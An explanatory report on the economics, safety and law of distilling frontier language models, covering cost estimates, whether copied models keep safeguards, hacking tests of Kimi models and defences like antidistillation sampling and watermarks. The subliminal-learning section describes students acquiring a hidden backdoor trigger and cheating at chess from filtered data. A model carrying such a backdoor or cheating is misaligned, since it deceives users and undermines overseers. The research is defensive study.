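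### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known cost figure in this debate is the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for training V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down this figure, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Later training, such as fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
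| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data, so it is the price of renting GPUs for one successful run rather than the full cost of developing V3. It also excludes the further training that produced R1.

The GPU-hours DeepSeek reports for V3 are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates that a model with V3's reported design and training data should need about 2.5 million, which is close to DeepSeek's number. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million, 11 times as many as DeepSeek reports, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Much of that difference comes from the models' designs rather than from copying, because V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion.

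In their September advisory, the US agencies call the $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it leaves out "the true cost" of the data DeepSeek acquired through distillation, but they don't say how much that was. Most of the teacher models they list came out after V3, so it is also unclear how much of that data was used to train it.

The omitted data was probably not a large expense for DeepSeek. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the teachers on the list, cost $15 per million output tokens. At that price, the four billion tokens that Epoch AI considers enough to distil R1 would have cost $60,000, about 1% of the published figure. Even 100 billion tokens would have cost only $1.5 million. The agencies may instead mean the presumably far larger sum that American companies spent to develop the teachers, but a training bill doesn't normally include a supplier's research costs.

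The agencies are right that $5.6 million understates the cost of V3, but the main reason is probably the research that DeepSeek excluded from that figure rather than distilled data. If DeepSeek, like other AI companies, spent more than half of its compute on experiments, the full computing cost would be over $11 million, before salaries.

### Narrow skills, coding agents and frontier models

Copying a narrow skill is cheap. Shen and colleagues spent about $1,300 to specialise an agent in a single software project. They tried this on three projects, and the agent matched its teacher on two. A few failed attempts would bring the total to several thousand dollars, which a small company could afford.

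A good coding agent costs more, and the estimates are less certain. Shen and colleagues' predictions for the cost of matching Devstral-Small-2, a strong open-weight coding model, range from $6,000 to $47,000. Two of their predictions for the same teacher and API are $7,000 and $23,000. An agent that could compete with the best commercial ones would also need a much larger base model and a long period of reinforcement learning. The trajectories would cost $86,000 or more, and a reinforcement learning run like MiniMax-M1's would cost half a million. A total budget of one to several million dollars therefore seems realistic, which is cheap for a technology company but not for a university group.

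For a frontier model, the teacher's text is a minor expense. Anthropic's September report alleges about 190 million exchanges. If all of them were steps in tasks like those in the budget above, they would cost several companies a total of about $4 million at Fable 5.2's prices. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments cost each of those companies far more. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for a gap of that size, though distillation probably narrows the gap severalfold.

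## Safeguards in copied models, and limits on copying

Many companies can afford to copy a skill from a stronger model, so it matters whether the copy also acquires the teacher's safeguards. Published accounts seem to disagree. Gudibande and colleagues tested their ChatGPT imitations on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts that can lead language models to write abusive text. The imitations wrote less toxic text than their base models, and training on more of ChatGPT's answers reduced the toxicity further, because they learned to decline as ChatGPT does. Anthropic, by contrast, warned in February 2026 that illicitly copied models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, likewise write that students often don't inherit a teacher's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

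### Which safeguards reach the student

Both accounts can be right, because the outcome depends on the training data. Gudibande and colleagues used conversations between ChatGPT and members of the public. Some of those people had presumably asked for things that ChatGPT wouldn't provide, so the data included refusals, and the students learned to copy them along with the rest of ChatGPT's manner. A developer who wants a coding agent sends the teacher bugs to fix. The teacher is unlikely to refuse these requests, and if it does, its answer will fail the tests and many developers will discard it. A student could therefore train on 100,000 such trajectories that contain no refusals.

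A provider may also use safeguards outside the model, such as screening requests and answers with separate programs, watching accounts for signs of misuse, and closing those that break its rules. A student can't learn these from the model's answers because they are part of the service. The owner of a copy can build similar safeguards, but once the owner publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without them.

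### Tests of open-weight models

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, which the US government says Moonshot trained partly on Claude's outputs. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations or exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). To measure what the closed American models could do, the testers switched off the system-level safeguards that are on in the public versions.

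K3 was much weaker at hacking than the best American models. One test simulates an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the leading American models reached step 28.5 on average. Another test uses 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, an exploit that can run any code the attacker chooses, while the leading models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

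K3 had come much closer to the American models in ordinary programming than in hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. American models' safeguards block many answers about attacking software, so a company that copies the models doesn't get those answers in its training data. If that is right, a teacher's safeguards limit what its students learn even when the students don't inherit them. But hacking may simply be harder than the programming on which K3 did well, and the tests don't separate the two explanations.

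A model's refusals also reflect its own maker's choices. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. Refusals are also easy to mismeasure. Anzen Research cautions that some refusal figures in its audit of K3 reflect the hosting company's filter, which doesn't come with the downloaded weights.

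### Removing hacking material from training

A developer can try not to teach a model a dangerous skill, instead of teaching it to refuse. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the company removed cybersecurity data from both the training text and the reinforcement learning environments. The scores below are from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, as reported in Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

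| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only a sixth of its improvement over K3. The released model was still excellent at programming, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Much of its hacking ability probably survived because exploiting a flaw takes many of the same skills as finding and fixing one. If so, a student model that learns only software repair from its teacher may still become better at attacks.

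Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would raise the absolute limit of hacking ability. By its own figures, K3.1 Pro would have overtaken DeepSeek's open model without the removal, which kept it below. But under that standard, the acceptable level of hacking ability rises whenever a rival publishes a stronger model.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Screening the training data may not be enough to control what a student learns. In an experiment on what Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning, a teacher told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, note that this also works through code and reasoning traces, but mainly when teacher and student start from the same model. In their explanation, the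 instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student with the same starting weights can best predict those numbers by learning the same shift, which also makes it like owls, but in another model the same direction would mean something else.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, showed that skills can pass to a student in the same way. They trained a teacher to count letters in phrases, had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions, and filtered out anything related to counting or spelling. Training on the remaining text raised a student's letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%. The teacher scored 95.2%, so the student closed 48% of the gap without seeing an example of the task.

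The researchers also transferred unwanted traits through sequences of numbers. One student learned a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. It responded in French to 23.5% of prompts containing a woman's name and to none containing a man's. Another student tried to cheat in 58.3% of chess games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without the training. Both students learned from the teacher's probabilities, which customers who receive only text don't have.

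Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it depended on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and that it disappeared when the whole model was trained. It also usually faded if the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find the effect after training a whole model. It also found the effect between models without a common origin, though much less often and more weakly. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points among those students. Between Pythia and OLMo models, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

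A company that trains a Qwen model on Claude's text should therefore expect little of this. The risk is greater when both models are copies of the same one, as when Luo and colleagues used CodeLlama to write the training data for a second CodeLlama. Reading the data may not reveal a hidden fault in the first copy.

### Hiding the reasoning

To prevent copying, a provider can start by withholding the model's reasoning trace or showing only a summary. Google's Gemini used to show its full traces, and Lambert suggested in Interconnects that Google probably began hiding them for fear of distillation. When traces are hidden, customers lose a way to check how the model reached an answer, and researchers lose useful material. Some prominent early work on reasoning models relied on Gemini's traces.

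*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) measured the protection this gives. Jiang had the open-weight model Qwen3-14B answer 10,000 prompts, altered the answers in nine ways, and trained a smaller Qwen student on each version. Removing the worked steps cut the student's score on a mathematics test from 67.8% to 31.4%, but didn't lower its programming score. A finished function may show a student most of what it needs. The student could also program well before training, so it may have had little to learn. Guha and colleagues found that traces matter more for hard contest problems.

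The removal also made the answers worse for users, lowering the teacher's score on the same mathematics test from 78.4% to 12.6%. A commercial reasoning model should lose much less, because it normally writes a separate answer after its reasoning, whereas Jiang's teacher worked out the problem within the answer.

### Detecting unusual traffic

A single request from someone copying a model can look like any other customer's. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which is harmless until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic uses software to look for such patterns and for attempts to draw out reasoning traces. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. They also recommend that AI companies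 and cloud providers share what they find, because a campaign spread across several services may look small on each.

Detection leaves the model's answers unchanged for most customers, but it will wrongly flag some honest ones. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to copiers, and its software flags 90% of the copiers and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 copiers and 9,990 honest customers, so 92% of the flagged accounts would belong to honest customers. Researchers and software firms that send many similar requests would be especially likely to be wrongly flagged. A provider can reduce these errors by combining several signals or having staff review each case, but that means collecting more information about its customers.

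### Altering the outputs

The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. Savani and colleagues' antidistillation sampling makes a teacher's text worse training material while trying to keep it useful to a reader. The provider can't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. It makes a second version of the stand-in by nudging the weights in the direction that most harms its performance on a chosen task. Whenever the teacher is about to write a token, each candidate $v$ gets the score

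$$\frac{\log p_T(v)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\frac{\log p_{\text{worse}}(v) - \log p_{\text{stand-in}}(v)}{\epsilon},$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's probability, $\tau$ the temperature, $\epsilon$ the size of the nudge and $\lambda$ the strength of the defence. The second term is high for tokens that the worsened stand-in finds more likely than the original does. Training on those tokens should push a student in the same harmful direction.

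For example, suppose that at $\tau = 1$ the teacher gives two phrasings probabilities of 60% and 40%, and that the second term is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The weights become 0.60 and $0.40 \times e = 1.09$, so the teacher now chooses the second phrasing 64% of the time. Either phrasing would suit a reader, but the effects of such choices accumulate over thousands of tokens.

In mathematics tests, training on the teacher's traces left a student worse than before, while the teacher could still answer 70% of problems correctly. Making the teacher's choices random enough to give the same protection would have reduced its accuracy to 20%. The stand-in and the student came from different model families, so the provider doesn't have to guess exactly which model the student is. But raising $\lambda$ lowers the teacher's accuracy, and the experiments didn't include programming, where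 one badly chosen token can break a program.

Accuracy doesn't measure all the drawbacks either. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) points out that a trace can lead to the right answer and still be unnatural or hard to use. Later methods try to keep traces readable. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes rewriting traces to remove self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait". These words give a reader little information, but they are hard for a student model to predict, so they strongly influence its training. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), Ma, Yeoh and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the traces, which made them much less useful to students without lowering the teacher's performance.

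Cruder changes did little in Jiang's experiments. A student trained on heavily paraphrased outputs scored 69.4% in mathematics, slightly above the 67.8% without any defence. Replacing 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones lowered the student's conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of ten, but its programming score was higher, at 93.9% compared with 91.5%. A provider that did this to everyone would give honest customers wrong answers 30% of the time and do little to prevent copying.

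*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) therefore proposes changing the model's style only for suspicious requests, and keeping the answers correct. Most customers would be unaffected, but the method's fairness depends on how accurate the detector is. If a provider also made the answers worse, a wrongly flagged programmer might put faulty code into a product without knowing why it was faulty. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes defences against distillation as at an early stage, so these results may not apply to commercial services.

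### Marking the outputs

A provider can also watermark its text with a pattern that a student model will pick up in training, then test a suspect model for that pattern. Ma and colleagues put watermarks into rewritten traces and detected them in students with essentially no false alarms. Watermarks don't prevent copying, but they could provide evidence that outsiders can check. The public allegations against Chinese companies lack such evidence.

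Watermarking can have little effect on users because the answers stay correct. But a watermark shows only that a student learned from marked text, not how its maker obtained the text. Customers publish Claude's answers and sell transcripts of their conversations, so a model might carry the mark even if its maker never opened an account. A watermark also does not measure how much the student gained.

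### Restricting access

Anthropic bans sales in China and to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It has also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups. These checks make bulk copying harder, but they burden students, researchers and small firms with legitimate uses for the model.

A company could go further and offer its best model only inside its own products. Lambert considers this the natural choice if copying is an extreme risk, but expects no leading company to give up its API soon. A company that did would lose the customers who build their software on it.

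*America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, proposes that frontier companies instead sell verified American and allied firms licences to use their outputs as training data. The licences could cover older models and leave out the most sensitive biological and hacking skills. The essay argues that without such licences, American developers depend on Chinese open-weight models as teachers. Thinking Machines, for example, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model. Sequoia invests in companies that would benefit from such licences.

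### Contracts and the law

In Interconnects, Lambert writes that providers have mostly not enforced their ban on using their models' outputs to train competing models. Lambert knows of only one prominent case before the Chinese ones in which a provider restricted a corporate account. Such training is common in the United States too. Elon Musk, asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, answered "Partly."

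Distilling a model in breach of a contract isn't necessarily theft. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) finds that no form of US intellectual property fits distillation well. Copyright requires a human author, which a model's output may not have. Distillation doesn't by itself copy a patented method. Trade secret law protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, but anyone with an account can obtain a model's ordinary answers. A trade secret claim would be stronger for hidden reasoning traces.

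Sokhansanj sees more promise in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, breaking a website's terms has generally not been enough to violate the act, but using false identities to regain access after a provider has cut it off might be. The offence would then be the fraudulent access, regardless of what the customer did with the model's output.

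In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would allow sanctions. In its memo of the same month, the White House called legitimate distillation a vital part of creating open models, but also promised to help companies resist foreign campaigns. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) notes that the bill covers only closed-source models, and wants Congress to add explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing. It also asks the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each organisation it designates, because a mistaken designation could do serious harm.

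Lambert fears that even a law that never mentions open models could make them too risky to use. If training on a rival's outputs made a model legally suspect, American universities and small companies might have to give up most Chinese open-weight models, and he estimates that replacements would take at least six months to build and gain users. He expects that Chinese companies would keep copying. Lambert has a stake in the outcome because the Olmo models he works on learned from a mix of open and closed teachers, but the same is true of much of the research on imitation, including most of the experiments that show how well it works.

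Sokhansanj wants CAISI to investigate before Congress goes further. It could test whether copying adds much to a model's dangerous abilities, whether the copy keeps the original's safeguards, and whether existing open-weight models would help an attacker as much as a copied model would.
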